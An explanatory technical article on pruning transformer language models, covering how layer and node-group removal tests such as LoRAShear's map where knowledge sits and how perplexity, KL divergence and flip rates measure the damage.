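# Which layers of a pretrained language model carry the most knowledge, and how removing parts measures it

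## Layers, perplexity and pruning

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every candidate for the next word or word fragment. The standard design is the transformer, a stack of layers with the same architecture but different weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Because the layers have the same form, researchers can delete one, run the rest, and measure how much worse the predictions become.

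Researchers remove layers from pretrained language models for two reasons. Large models are expensive to run, and one that can lose a quarter of its layers with little harm can be made cheaper by removing them. Removing layers can also provide evidence about how a network stores what it has learned. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) delete layers to study how a model's weights store knowledge.

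### From token to prediction

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), "thanks for all the" becomes 5, 4000, 10532 and 2224. Each number identifies one row of a table called the embedding matrix. That row is a vector of d numbers, where d is the same throughout the model (512 in the original transformer of 2017). The model also needs the order of the tokens, and the simplest scheme adds a second learned vector for each token's position.

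The vectors then pass through the layers, which many papers call "blocks". A model may have 12, 96 or more of them. Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part, or MLP (multilayer perceptron).

Attention moves information between tokens. For each token, it computes three vectors called the query, key and value. It compares the token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier tokens, turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to 1, and outputs the weighted sum of those tokens' values. In "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", the computation for "it" can give high weight to "chicken" and "road", the two nouns it might refer to. A layer runs several of these computations, called heads, in parallel, and each head has its own weight matrices.

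The MLP processes each token's vector separately. It multiplies the vector by one weight matrix to get a longer vector (2,048 entries in the original transformer), applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to length d. The entries of the longer vector are the layer's hidden neurons.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by an unembedding matrix, which is often the embedding matrix with its rows and columns swapped. This gives one score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

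### Why a layer can go missing

Neither part of a layer overwrites the vector it receives. Each computes something from that vector and adds the result back to it. Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, writes the update as two steps, attention first and then the MLP:

x′(l) = x(l) + attention(x(l))

x(l+1) = x′(l) + MLP(x′(l))

The formulas leave out a normalization step that rescales the numbers before each part. The running vector for each token is called the residual stream. Taking both steps together gives the residual update:

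x(l+1) = x(l) + f(x(l))

Here x(l) is the stream as it enters layer l, and f(x(l)) is everything the layer adds. Every layer has its own weights, so f differs from layer to layer although the notation hides this. If the model has L layers, numbered 0 to L−1, substituting each update into the next unrolls the stack into a sum:

x(L) = x(0) + f(x(0)) + f(x(1)) + … + f(x(L−1))

The final vector is the token's embedding plus one contribution from each layer. Deleting layer l means dropping its contribution and setting x(l+1) = x(l). The next layer still receives a vector of the right length, which contains the embedding and every earlier contribution. In a network without the x(l) term, each layer's output would replace the previous vector entirely, so there would be no running sum to pass on when a layer is deleted.

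The terms in the sum are not independent, as Gromov and colleagues stress, because each layer takes the result of the layers before it as input. Deleting one layer out of 80 therefore doesn't simply remove about an eightieth of the output, since it also changes what the later layers add. Suppose the stream were a single number, 10, and two layers each added a tenth of whatever they received. The full model would go from 10 to 11 to 12.1. Without the first layer, the second would take in 10 and put out 11. The output would fall by 1.1, of which 1 is the first layer's missing contribution and 0.1 is the drop in the second layer's contribution.

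In a real stack this effect runs through every later layer, and in general it could be very damaging. Gromov and colleagues therefore expected deletion to do little harm only where the stream changes slowly, so that x(l+1) is nearly equal to x(l). For several consecutive layers, the vector leaving the last must resemble the vector entering the first.

### Cross-entropy loss and perplexity

The usual measure of the harm is the one that training itself minimizes. During pretraining a model predicts each next token in a very large body of text, and the text supplies the right answer. At each position the cross-entropy loss, as Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define it, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 1 costs nothing, and the cost grows without limit as the probability approaches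 0. Over n tokens with probabilities p1 to pn, one takes the average:

loss = −(log p1 + log p2 + … + log pn) / n

Perplexity is the exponential of this average. Equivalently, it is the product of the n probabilities raised to the power −1/n:

perplexity = exp(loss) = (p1 × p2 × … × pn)^(−1/n)

If a model gives the correct tokens in a four-token text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8, the product of these probabilities is 1/256. The fourth root of 256 is 4, so the perplexity is 4. The table below compares this model with two imaginary damaged versions of it.

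| Correct token | Full model | Every probability halved | One probability collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Second | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| Third | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| Fourth | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/128 |
| Average loss | 1.39 | 2.08 | 2.08 |
| Perplexity | 4 | 8 | 8 |

Pruning can double a model's perplexity by making it slightly worse at predicting every token, or by leaving it almost unable to predict one token and just as good at the rest. Because perplexity is an average, it does not distinguish these cases on its own.

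A perplexity of 4 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing evenly among four tokens. The lecture notes *Probabilistic Language Models 1.0* describe the two extremes. A model that predicts every token correctly with certainty scores 1, and one that guesses evenly over a vocabulary of V words scores V. The textbook chapter *N-gram Language Models* gives an example with a language of three words: red, blue and green. A model that gives each word a probability of 1/3 has perplexity 3 on any text. If it gives red 0.8 and the others 0.1 each, its perplexity on "red red red red blue" drops to 1.89, because most of the text is easy to predict.

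Real models score higher than that. In *Prune, Update and Trim*, Coello de Portugal Mecke, Hanika and Schmidt-Thieme (2026) measured a perplexity of 6.4 for Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, on WikiText-2, a standard set of Wikipedia text. The much smaller Qwen3-0.6B scored 21.0. They also compared several ways of removing half of a model's weights. The method that did the least damage left the Llama model at about 35, while two methods that delete whole layers raised its perplexity to 14,208 and 52,736. With 90% of the weights removed, both layer-deleting methods raised it above 1.8 million. Perplexity can exceed V because a damaged model can give the correct token less probability than blind guessing would.

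The comparison between the Llama and Qwen models is loose, because perplexity depends on how the tokenizer splits the text. Jurafsky and Martin advise comparing only models that share a tokenizer, which the pruned and full models in a removal experiment always do. Some researchers prefer KL divergence, which measures how much the pruned and full models' entire next-token distributions differ and so needs no correct answer.

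### Kinds of pruning

Pruning means removing weights from a trained network. The methods differ in the size and shape of what they take out.

The finest-grained approach sets the individual weights that seem to matter least to zero, and it often preserves a model's performance well even when most weights are gone. But the matrices stay the same size, and ordinary hardware and software gain little from the zeros. According to *Locality-Aware Redundancy Pruning for LLM Depth Compression* (2026), practical speedups often require specialized code. Structured pruning removes whole components instead, leaving a smaller model with ordinary dense matrices.

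Width pruning is structured pruning inside the layers. It narrows the weight matrices by removing hidden neurons, attention heads or channels (positions in the residual stream). Removing any of these deletes weights from more than one matrix. In the original transformer's MLP, a hidden neuron has 512 incoming weights in the first matrix and 512 outgoing weights in the second, so deleting the neuron means deleting all 1,024 (and a bias term). Removing a channel affects every layer, since each layer takes its input from the residual stream and adds its output to it. Operators whose weights are coupled in this way form a node group.

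Attention heads in recent models are coupled in the same way. In Llama 3 and Qwen3, several query heads share one key head and one value head to save memory. Coello de Portugal Mecke and colleagues therefore remove a key-value head together with all the query heads that depend on it. They treat head pruning as a separate category, whereas *Unifying Depth and Width Pruning for LLMs via Binary Knapsack Optimization* (2026) classifies it as width pruning. The choice matters little as long as a comparison uses one definition throughout.

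Depth pruning removes whole layers, or sometimes only the attention part or only the MLP of a layer. The residual update makes this possible, and every remaining matrix keeps its shape. Layers run one after another, so deleting one directly saves time. But the method is coarse, because deleting a layer removes all of its heads and neurons, including any that the model needed.

Pruned models often get a short run of further training, called healing, to repair the damage. Gromov and colleagues healed theirs on 164 or 328 million tokens of web text, using a method that let each experiment fit on a single graphics processor. Without healing, each model's loss rose to the level of random guessing at roughly the point where its accuracy on multiple-choice questions collapsed. Healing delayed the collapse in accuracy only a little but had a much larger effect on the loss. In the 80-layer Llama-2-70B,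 the healed loss rose slowly and smoothly until at least 80% of the layers were removed, while accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and problem solving, fell sharply when between 40% and 50% were removed.

A low loss after healing is therefore weak evidence that a model can still answer questions. It is also weak evidence that the deleted layers did nothing, since healing changes the remaining weights. To learn what the full model was using, researchers have to test the pruned model before healing it.

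### What "knowledge" means here

A removal test deletes or disables one part of the model, keeps the rest unchanged, and compares the output with the full model's. If the output changes greatly, the model relies on that part. If it changes little, the part is redundant on the test text but may still matter on other text.

Several papers describe the results in terms of knowledge. In *LoRAShear*, a method for pruning language models on a small computing budget, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2023) include a step called knowledge distribution analysis. They pruned one node group at a time from the first version of LLaMA and measured the change in perplexity. They write that knowledge is "unevenly distributed" across the model because pruning some groups changed the perplexity far more than pruning others.

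Perplexity measures "knowledge" in a wide sense, because next-token prediction draws on almost everything a model has picked up from text. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with sentences whose last word a model must learn to supply. One needs the fact that Virginia Woolf wrote *A Room of One's Own*, another the square root of 4, and another the sense that "enormous" is a stronger word than "big". A rise in perplexity could come from the loss of any of these, or from damage that has little to do with facts. For example, deleting the embedding matrix would ruin every prediction, but this wouldn't show that the matrix had held all the model's facts. Gromov and colleagues use "knowledge" more narrowly, for whatever a model needs to answer benchmark questions, and they test it with those questions. In the wide sense, a layer that carries much "knowledge" is one the model relies on heavily for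 its predictions. Whether it also stores facts has to be tested separately.

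## How LoRAShear removes node groups one at a time

LoRAShear prunes a language model on one GPU within a couple of days. Before permanently removing anything, it tests the model's parts one at a time to find those that pruning should leave alone. The way the model's weight matrices fit together determines what counts as a part.

### Why weights come in coupled groups

Chen and colleagues ran their test on the first version of LLaMA, a family of models that Meta released in 2023. The smallest model has about 7 billion weights, 32 layers, 32 attention heads per layer and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers per token (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023, *LLaMA*).

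Its MLP has three matrices, where the original transformer had two. Two of them each turn the 4,096 numbers into 11,008. The MLP passes one result through a nonlinear function and multiplies it by the other, entry by entry. The third matrix turns the product back into 4,096 numbers. Hidden neuron 7 is one row of each widening matrix and one column of the narrowing matrix, so deleting it removes 3 × 4,096 = 12,288 weights.

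Deleting the neuron from only one widening matrix would leave vectors of 11,007 and 11,008 entries, which the MLP can't multiply together. Deleting neuron 7 from one matrix and neuron 9 from the other would keep the lengths equal, so the model would still run, but the MLP would multiply some mismatched entries and the predictions would be bad.

*LLM-Pruner* (Ma, Fang and Wang, 2023) compared removing coupled weights together with choosing what to remove from each matrix separately. The full LLaMA-7B had a perplexity of 12.6 on WikiText-2. Removing about 20% of its weights, with coupled weights removed together, raised perplexity to 19.1. Choosing separately for each matrix raised it to 68,378, and fine-tuning brought that down only to 13,307.

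An attention head works on 4,096 / 32 = 128 numbers. It has three matrices of 4,096 × 128 weights, for the query, key and value, and a fourth of the same size that turns its output back into 4,096 numbers. Together they hold about 2.1 million weights.

Removing a channel affects the most matrices, because deleting one of the 4,096 positions in the residual stream removes a row or column from every matrix in the model. The numbers below assume LLaMA's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

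| Removable unit in LLaMA-7B | Where its weights are | Weights removed |
|---|---|---|
| One MLP neuron | 3 matrices in one layer | 12,288 |
| One attention head | 4 matrices in one layer | 2,097,152 |
| One channel | All 226 matrices, plus the normalization steps | 1,645,121 |

Each channel holds exactly 1/4,096 of the model's weights. A head holds more, but all of its weights are in one layer.

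### Finding the groups with a dependency graph

An engineer can work out these groupings by hand for one architecture. Doing it for every new model is slow and easy to get wrong, and Fang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *DepGraph*, automated it for neural networks in general. They treat the input and the output of each operator (a matrix multiplication, an addition, a normalization) as separate nodes in a graph, because a weight matrix can lose rows without losing columns. Then they draw links according to two rules:

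- The output of one operator and the input of the next always get a link, since they are the same vector.
- The input and output of a single operator get a link only if deleting an entry on one side deletes it on the other. This holds for normalization, for example, but not for a weight matrix.

A complete group contains a starting node and every node connected to it through links, directly or indirectly. In LLaMA's MLP, a search from one widening matrix's output passes through the entry-by-entry multiplication to the other widening matrix's output, then to the narrowing matrix's input. It stops there because the narrowing matrix's output is a different vector. A search from that output reaches the addition to the residual stream and continues to every layer.

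LoRAShear starts from a similar algorithm in *OTOv2* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2023), an earlier method with the same lead author. The algorithm sorts operators by their role. Some hold weights and can change a vector's length, some combine several vectors, and some, like normalization, only rescale the vector they receive. The algorithm puts operators that must use the same vector length in the same connected piece of the graph, then uses these pieces to identify the coupled weights. It leaves out any piece attached to the model's final output, because the model needs one score for every token in the vocabulary.

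*OTOv2* also defines the removable unit. A structure is removable if the network's matrices still fit together without it, even if the predictions become terrible. It is minimal if it cannot be divided into smaller removable structures.

A node group contains many removable units. In one layer of LLaMA-7B, the MLP's three matrices form a node group whose removable units are its 11,008 neurons. The four attention matrices form another, whose removable units are the 32 heads. LoRAShear's removal test goes through the model one node group at a time and deletes a share of the units in each.

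### What LoRA adapters change

Training all 7 billion weights while pruning them takes more memory than many researchers have. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, avoids this by freezing the original weights and training small matrices beside them. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *LoRAPrune*, write the resulting weights as

W = W0 + BA

Here W0 is the frozen matrix, and B and A are two thin matrices whose product has the same shape as W0. Their shared inner dimension is the rank, which Ma and colleagues set to 8. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix then has 65,536 trainable numbers and 16.8 million frozen ones.

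LoRA adapters cause two problems for grouping algorithms. Algorithms such as the one in *OTOv2* group trainable weights, but in a model with LoRA the weights worth deleting are frozen. Each adapter also adds two matrices with a narrow vector between them. An ordinary dependency graph would treat the 8 entries of that vector as units to prune, although removing them would hardly shrink the model.

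Chen and colleagues therefore treat the two adapter matrices as one "composed operator" with its own node group. The output-side adapter matrix also belongs to a second node group, because the model adds its output to the frozen matrix's output and the two outputs must have the same length. These node groups overlap, unlike those in an ordinary network.

Each cut in a frozen matrix now comes with a small cut in its adapter. If all three MLP matrices have adapters of rank 8, deleting a neuron removes its 12,288 frozen weights and 24 adapter weights. After pruning, the adapters still have the right shape to merge into the frozen weights. This matters for speed, since Zhang and colleagues found that a model ran nearly 54% slower with unmerged LoRA adapters.

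### The removal test

With the node groups in hand, Chen and colleagues run the knowledge distribution analysis. It requires an evaluation dataset, one or more pruning ratios, a proxy (a cheap score for how important a unit is) and a fraction γ between 0 and 1. The procedure has five steps:

1. Take one node group and remove the set share of its units, using the proxy to choose which ones. Leave the rest of the model unchanged.
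2. Run the pruned model on the evaluation dataset and measure how far its output deviates from the full model's.
3. Put the removed units back, and repeat the first two steps for every other node group.
4. Sort the node groups by deviation.
5. Mark the fraction γ with the largest deviations as unprunable, and the rest as prunable.

For example, a hypothetical model has four layers, each with one attention group and one MLP group. Its perplexity on the evaluation text is 12.0, and the test removes 25% of the units from one group at a time.

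| Node group | Perplexity after removal | Deviation | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 attention | 15.1 | 3.1 | 3 |
| Layer 1 MLP | 30.0 | 18.0 | 1 |
| Layer 2 attention | 12.3 | 0.3 | 7 |
| Layer 2 MLP | 12.9 | 0.9 | 5 |
| Layer 3 attention | 12.2 | 0.2 | 8 |
| Layer 3 MLP | 12.6 | 0.6 | 6 |
| Layer 4 attention | 13.0 | 1.0 | 4 |
| Layer 4 MLP | 17.4 | 5.4 | 2 |

If γ is 0.25, the procedure protects 0.25 × 8 = 2 groups, the MLPs of layers 1 and 4. The attention group of layer 1 can still be pruned, although it is three times as sensitive as any group in the middle layers. Raising γ to 0.375 would protect it too. Because γ sets the number of protected groups regardless of how large the deviations are, two of the eight groups would be marked unprunable even if removing any of them did almost no harm. Protecting some groups also means pruning more from the rest. If all eight groups were the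 same size, removing 20% of the weights would mean taking about 27% from each of the other six.

Each test starts from the full model, so the order of the tests makes no difference. However, no test removes two groups at once. Pruning the attention groups of layers 2 and 3 separately adds 0.3 and 0.2 to the perplexity, but pruning both might add more than 0.5, because damage to layer 2 changes the input to layer 3.

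### The map of LLaMA

Chen and colleagues found that in LLaMA, removing the first few or last few node groups affected perplexity much more than removing the rest. They recommend not pruning the most sensitive groups. Other measures of deviation, compared in a later section, can give a different picture.

They do this because the proxy can't be relied on to spare these groups by itself. The later pruning stage ranks units by such a score and may still pick some from a sensitive group. Ko, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *HESSO*, explain how this happens with a common type of score, the Taylor score. It uses the slope of the loss at the weights' present values to estimate what the loss would be if the weights were zero, so the possible error grows as the weights get farther from zero. When they pruned Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion weights, by simple Taylor scores, perplexity reached 438.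 When they recalculated the scores several times while shrinking the candidate weights toward zero, it was 28.6.

An earlier experiment on the same family of models supports the LLaMA result. Ma and colleagues removed groups from one layer at a time and also found that the first and last layers were the most sensitive, so their method doesn't prune the first three layers or the last one. They also compared pruning heads and neurons, which can leave chosen layers intact, with pruning channels, which can't because every channel runs through the whole model. With about 20% of LLaMA-7B removed and no fine-tuning, perplexity was 19.1 after pruning heads and neurons and 74.6 after pruning channels. They attributed the gap to the damage channel pruning does to the first and last layers. That fits the map, but the evidence is indirect because the two kinds of pruning differ in other ways too.

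Group size can distort comparisons within a layer. In LLaMA-7B, a layer's MLP has about 135 million weights and its attention part about 67 million, so removing the same share of units from each removes twice as many weights from the MLP. But size can't explain why the first layer's MLP would matter more than the tenth's, because the two have the same shape.

The map covers only one model and one measure of deviation, and Chen and colleagues do not report the pruning ratio, the proxy, the evaluation dataset or γ. Their method allows several pruning ratios, but they don't explain how to combine the results into one ranking. Readers therefore can't tell whether a different ratio or dataset would have produced the same ranking. They described the results as preliminary and promised code and further experiments, but they last revised the paper on 31 October 2023, one week after posting it.

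The test also measures only the immediate damage. Ko and colleagues set a stricter standard for what they call an "indispensable structure". Removing it must raise the loss by at least a set amount, and further training within the user's means must fail to repair the damage. Removing a group can cause large immediate damage that further training easily repairs, in which case LoRAShear would protect the group unnecessarily.

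### From the map to a smaller model

After the test, LoRAShear prunes only the groups marked prunable, over several rounds. In each round, it selects the units with the lowest scores and pushes their weights toward zero over many training steps. Meanwhile, the adapters on the remaining units keep training, so those units can take over some of what the shrinking ones did. At the end of the round, LoRAShear merges these adapters into the frozen weights. After the last round, it deletes the zeroed units and makes the matching cuts in the matrices that follow.

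A recovery stage then fine-tunes the smaller model. Chen and colleagues check which sources of pretraining-style text (web pages, Wikipedia, books) the pruned model handles worst. They build a training set that favors those sources, train the model on it, and repeat until the results stop improving. Next they do the same with Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions with example answers. Most earlier methods for limited computing resources fine-tuned the pruned model on instructions alone.

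The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on seven multiple-choice benchmarks of common sense, reading and school science. The full model's average is 63.25.

| Method | 20% pruned | 50% pruned |
|---|---|---|
| LoRAShear | 62.22 | 51.63 |
| LoRAShear, recovery on instructions only | 60.63 | 50.39 |
| LoRAPrune | 60.05 | 49.71 |
| LLM-Pruner | 59.82 | 48.88 |

Chen and colleagues summarize this as a loss of about 1% at the lower ratio and 82% of performance preserved at the higher one. The 82% overstates what the model retains because it includes accuracy that guessing would achieve. Three of the seven benchmarks offer two choices per question and the others mostly four, so blind guessing would average about 36%. The full model scores about 27.5 points above guessing and the half-size model about 16, so the half-size model keeps 58% of the full model's margin.

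Chen and colleagues' results table also includes a second baseline for the same model, 68.59. Compared with that baseline, the 20% pruned model is more than 6 points worse, instead of 1. The two baselines differ because they come from different prompts. The higher one is from Touvron and colleagues, who didn't publish their prompts, so Ma and colleagues had to write their own. They got 63.25, with the biggest drop on the science benchmark OpenBookQA, from 57.2 to 42.4. The fairer comparison is with 63.25, because Chen and colleagues tested their pruned models with the same public evaluation software that Ma and colleagues used.

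Comparing LoRAShear's pruned model with the full model doesn't cleanly measure the damage from pruning, because only the pruned model had recovery training. With 20% of its weights removed, the pruned model beat the full model on two of the seven benchmarks. It scored 69.0 against 67.5 on the easier set of ARC science questions, and 67.6 against 67.0 on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to. Recovery training is the most likely explanation, and if it raised those scores, it probably also hid some of the damage on the other benchmarks.

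Another row of their table almost certainly contains a copying error. It lists WANDA, a method that zeroes individual weights, with an average of 57.23 at the 20% pruning ratio, but all seven benchmark scores in the row match, to the second decimal, those Ma and colleagues reported for an LLM-Pruner variant. The row therefore can't support a comparison with WANDA.

### How much the protection step contributes

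These results don't isolate the effect of the removal test, because Chen and colleagues varied only the recovery stage and never ran LoRAShear without the test. Leaving out the pretraining-style text lowered the score by 1.6 points at the 20% pruning ratio, which is most of LoRAShear's lead over the other methods. The version trained on instructions alone beat LoRAPrune by 0.6 points and LLM-Pruner by 0.8, and that margin combines any effects of the protection step and gradual pruning. LLM-Pruner also spares layers at both ends of the model, so it is a poor baseline for measuring the effect of protection.

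More recovery data can close the gap without any change to the pruning. When Ma and colleagues retrained their 20% pruned model on 2.59 million samples instead of 50,000, its average rose from 59.23 to 62.36, slightly above LoRAShear's 62.22.

The best evidence that protection matters comes from Ko and colleagues, who tried to prune Phi-2 with their own method. They report that the model's performance often collapsed beyond repair if they didn't first analyze its knowledge distribution and manually choose layers to skip. They don't give scores for the collapsed runs or say how many there were, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

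They also ran LoRAShear on Phi-2. With 20% of the weights removed, its average on the same seven benchmarks fell from 71.09 to 51.81, a loss of 19 points compared with 1 for LLaMA. Their own method, which finds the critical units automatically, scored 60.67. They attribute LoRAShear's weaker result to its reliance on LoRA, which they consider good at adjusting a well-trained model but poor at restoring a damaged one.

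## Ways to remove a part and to measure the change in output

To map knowledge in LLaMA, LoRAShear deleted a share of the units in each node group and measured the change in perplexity. Other researchers skip whole layers or replace a part's output with something else, and many compare the pruned model's predictions with the full model's instead of with the text. Whether a part looks redundant or important can depend on the combination of removal method and measure.

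### What goes in place of the missing part

Skipping a layer is the same as zeroing the vector it adds to the residual stream, since both leave x(l+1) = x(l). The earlier layers' outputs and the later layers' weights stay the same, but layer l+1 receives x(l) alone, whereas in training it received x(l) + f(x(l)).

Zeroing a layer's output can do damage in two ways. The later layers lose information, and they receive an input unlike those they received in training. Suppose a layer adds between 4 and 6 to one coordinate of the residual stream, depending on the token, and 5 on average. Zeroing the layer lowers that coordinate by about 5 for every token, although only the variation around 5 carried information about the token.

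Mean ablation avoids most of this shift by replacing the layer's contribution with its average over some reference text:

x(l+1) = x(l) + m(l)

In the example, m(l) is 5 at that position, so the later layers receive an error of at most 1. Mean ablation deletes the information that varies across the reference text and keeps what is constant, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains. The average can be computed separately for each token position, as *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) did with 20,000 samples. That paper also tried replacing the part's output with its output on a different input (resample ablation) and with the constant that gives the lowest loss (optimal ablation).

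According to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state for a model's parts. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) looked for a small submodel that could do one task and found zeroing too aggressive, because maintaining performance required keeping more parts than with mean ablation.

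The choice between zeroing and mean ablation often matters little. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) disabled the 1% of units most involved in a grammatical pattern and measured the drop in accuracy on grammar tests. Across patterns, the drops from the two methods had correlations of 0.988 to 0.999 in most of the model families tested, including Llama and Mistral, but 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2. The units in the families with high correlations had averages close to zero, while those in GPT-2 often did not. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), disabling the five attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for school math problems reduced performance on them by 40.6% with zeros and 36.3% with averages. The gap between the methods could be wider for a whole layer, which adds a larger vector than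 the units and heads disabled in these experiments.

Skipping a layer is the right test for someone who plans to delete it, since the deployed model will also run without that layer. Mean ablation is better for finding out whether the layer supplied information about the particular text.

Both methods measure a part's total effect on the output. *Successor Heads* (2023) splits this into a direct effect, from the part's own contribution to the final vector, and an indirect effect, from the changes it causes in later parts. A layer can have a large total effect mainly because later layers depend on its output.

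### Removing attention, the MLP or a share of units

Researchers can also disable only the attention or only the MLP in a layer. Without attention, the layer becomes x(l+1) = x(l) + MLP(x(l)), so its MLP is the first part to receive an unfamiliar input. Without the MLP, the layer becomes x(l+1) = x(l) + attention(x(l)), and only later layers receive a changed input.

Jo, Ko and colleagues (*Task-aware Block Pruning with Output Distribution Signals for Large Language Models*, 2026) remove only whole layers because they think removing one part disrupts the rest of the layer. But He, Sun and colleagues (*Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies*, 2026) removed eight attention parts from Mistral-7B without lowering its average score on multiple-choice questions. As in LLaMA, the MLPs are larger than the attention parts. Eight MLPs held 1.4 billion weights, while the eight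 attention parts held about 0.3 billion.

Pruning a share of a node group leaves the rest running. *NIRVANA* (Ai, Wei and colleagues, 2025) sets all the coupled weights of a neuron or head to zero, which gives the same output as deleting them. Later layers then receive a distorted version of the group's usual contribution. The size of the distortion depends on the share removed and on the score that picks the units. A group with many spare units may lose 25% of them with little effect and still be essential as a whole, so sensitivities from partial cuts and from whole-layer removal are not directly comparable.

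### Measures with and without correct answers

Let p(v) be the probability that the full model gives to token v at some position in a text, and q(v) the probability that the pruned model gives it.

| Measure | Formula | Standard of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in perplexity | perplexity(pruned) / perplexity(full) − 1 | The text's actual next tokens |
| Drop in task accuracy | accuracy(full) − accuracy(pruned) | An answer key |
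| KL divergence | Sum over v of p(v) × ln(p(v) / q(v)), averaged over positions | The full model's probabilities |
| Total variation | Half the sum over v of the absolute value of p(v) − q(v), averaged over positions | The full model's probabilities |
| Top-1 agreement | Share of positions where p and q have the same most likely token | The full model's first choice |

Perplexity and accuracy require correct answers, from the text itself or from an answer key. The other three use only the full model's output as the standard, even where it is wrong, so a pruned model that corrects one of the full model's mistakes gets a worse score on them.

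Researchers can also measure perplexity without outside text. *GLASS* (2025) has the full model write a response and then measures the pruned model's perplexity on that response.

Top-1 agreement is usually measured with teacher forcing, in which both models read the same text at every position. In *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026), researchers had Qwen3-8B answer 15 prompts, then gave the same tokens to a copy that stored its weights with fewer bits. The copy's choice of next token matched the original's at 6,407 positions and differed at 124, an agreement of 98.1%. Because the copy always read the original answer, one disagreement couldn't cause another.

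A small example shows how the measures can disagree. Suppose there are only three possible tokens. The full model gives them probabilities of (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), the pruned model gives them (0.5, 0.1, 0.4), and the first token is correct. Both models have a loss of −ln 0.5 = 0.693 and a perplexity of 2. Both also rank the correct token first, so neither accuracy nor top-1 agreement registers any damage. But the KL divergence is

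0.5 × ln(0.5/0.5) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.1) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4) = 0 + 0.555 − 0.139 = 0.416 nats

KL divergence is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. The loss depends only on the probability of the token that came next. If the second token had been correct, pruning would have raised the loss by 1.386. If the third had been correct, pruning would have lowered it by the same amount. Weighting the three cases by the full model's probabilities gives 0.5 × 0 + 0.4 × 1.386 − 0.1 × 1.386 = 0.416, which equals the KL divergence. KL divergence is therefore the average rise in loss on text sampled from the full model itself. On text that people wrote, the rise can be larger or smaller.

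The opposite disagreement occurs when two tokens are nearly tied. In the second column below, the first token is again the correct one.

| Measure | (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) becomes (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) | (0.41, 0.40, 0.19) becomes (0.40, 0.41, 0.19) |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 2 → 2 | 2.44 → 2.50 |
| KL divergence | 0.416 | 0.0002 |
| Total variation | 0.3 | 0.01 |
| Same most likely token | Yes | No |
| Pruned model correct | Yes | No |

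### From changed probabilities to changed answers

Over many tokens, KL divergence and top-1 agreement are closely related. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, compared 19 open models with 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies, including some with layers removed. On a given model and text, the share of positions where the most likely token changed (the flip rate) grew roughly with the square root of the KL divergence:

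flip rate ≈ κ × √KL

The number of flips grows roughly with the square root of KL divergence because a small disturbance of size ε changes the gap between the top two tokens in proportion to ε, while KL divergence grows with ε². A pruning method therefore has to cut KL divergence to about a quarter to halve the number of flips.

The constant κ ranged from 0.130 to 0.565 across models and texts, so a KL divergence of 0.04 could mean that 2.6% of top choices changed in one case and 11.3% in another. The main reason is that KL is averaged over tokens, and a few tokens can dominate the average. If 1% of the tokens have a KL divergence of 4 and the rest have none, the average is 0.04 and at most 1% of the top choices can change. School math problems come closer to this extreme than encyclopedia text, because most tokens in a worked solution are nearly certain. Total variation doesn't have this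 problem, and the flip rate was usually close to it (median ratio 1.05).

KL divergence is good enough for a sensitivity map, which compares parts of one model on one text. Felicio found that KL divergence put two altered copies in the wrong order in only 0.2% of such comparisons, versus 10.8% when the copies came from different models and texts. These figures cover pairs whose flip rates differed by at least 10%.

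KL divergence and flip rate don't measure whether the changed choices are worse. Felicio compared two ways of zeroing individual weights in Gemma-3-4B at the same KL divergence, 0.10, and nearly the same flip rate on math problems. One lowered accuracy by 33.3 points and the other raised it by 4.8.

Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, give a formula that separates the two things:

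change in score = volume × (2f − 1) / N

The change in score depends on the number of questions, the number of answers that switch between right and wrong (the volume), and the share of those switches that are improvements (the direction). Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers switch. If 50 are improvements, the score doesn't change, and if 20 are, it falls by 6 percentage points. KL divergence tracked the volume well but tracked the direction only on some tasks.

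Nikolić and colleagues compared output measures with benchmark scores on 69 compressed copies of two models. Over all copies, a higher KL divergence went with a lower average benchmark score, with rank correlations of −0.72 and −0.86. Among the copies closest to the full model, the correlations were 0.00 and −0.24, neither distinguishable from zero, and perplexity and top-1 agreement predicted scores no better. The copies were compressed by storing weights with fewer bits, not by removing parts. If the same holds for pruning, an output measure can identify the few layers whose removal would ruin a model but can't reliably rank the many whose removal does little damage.

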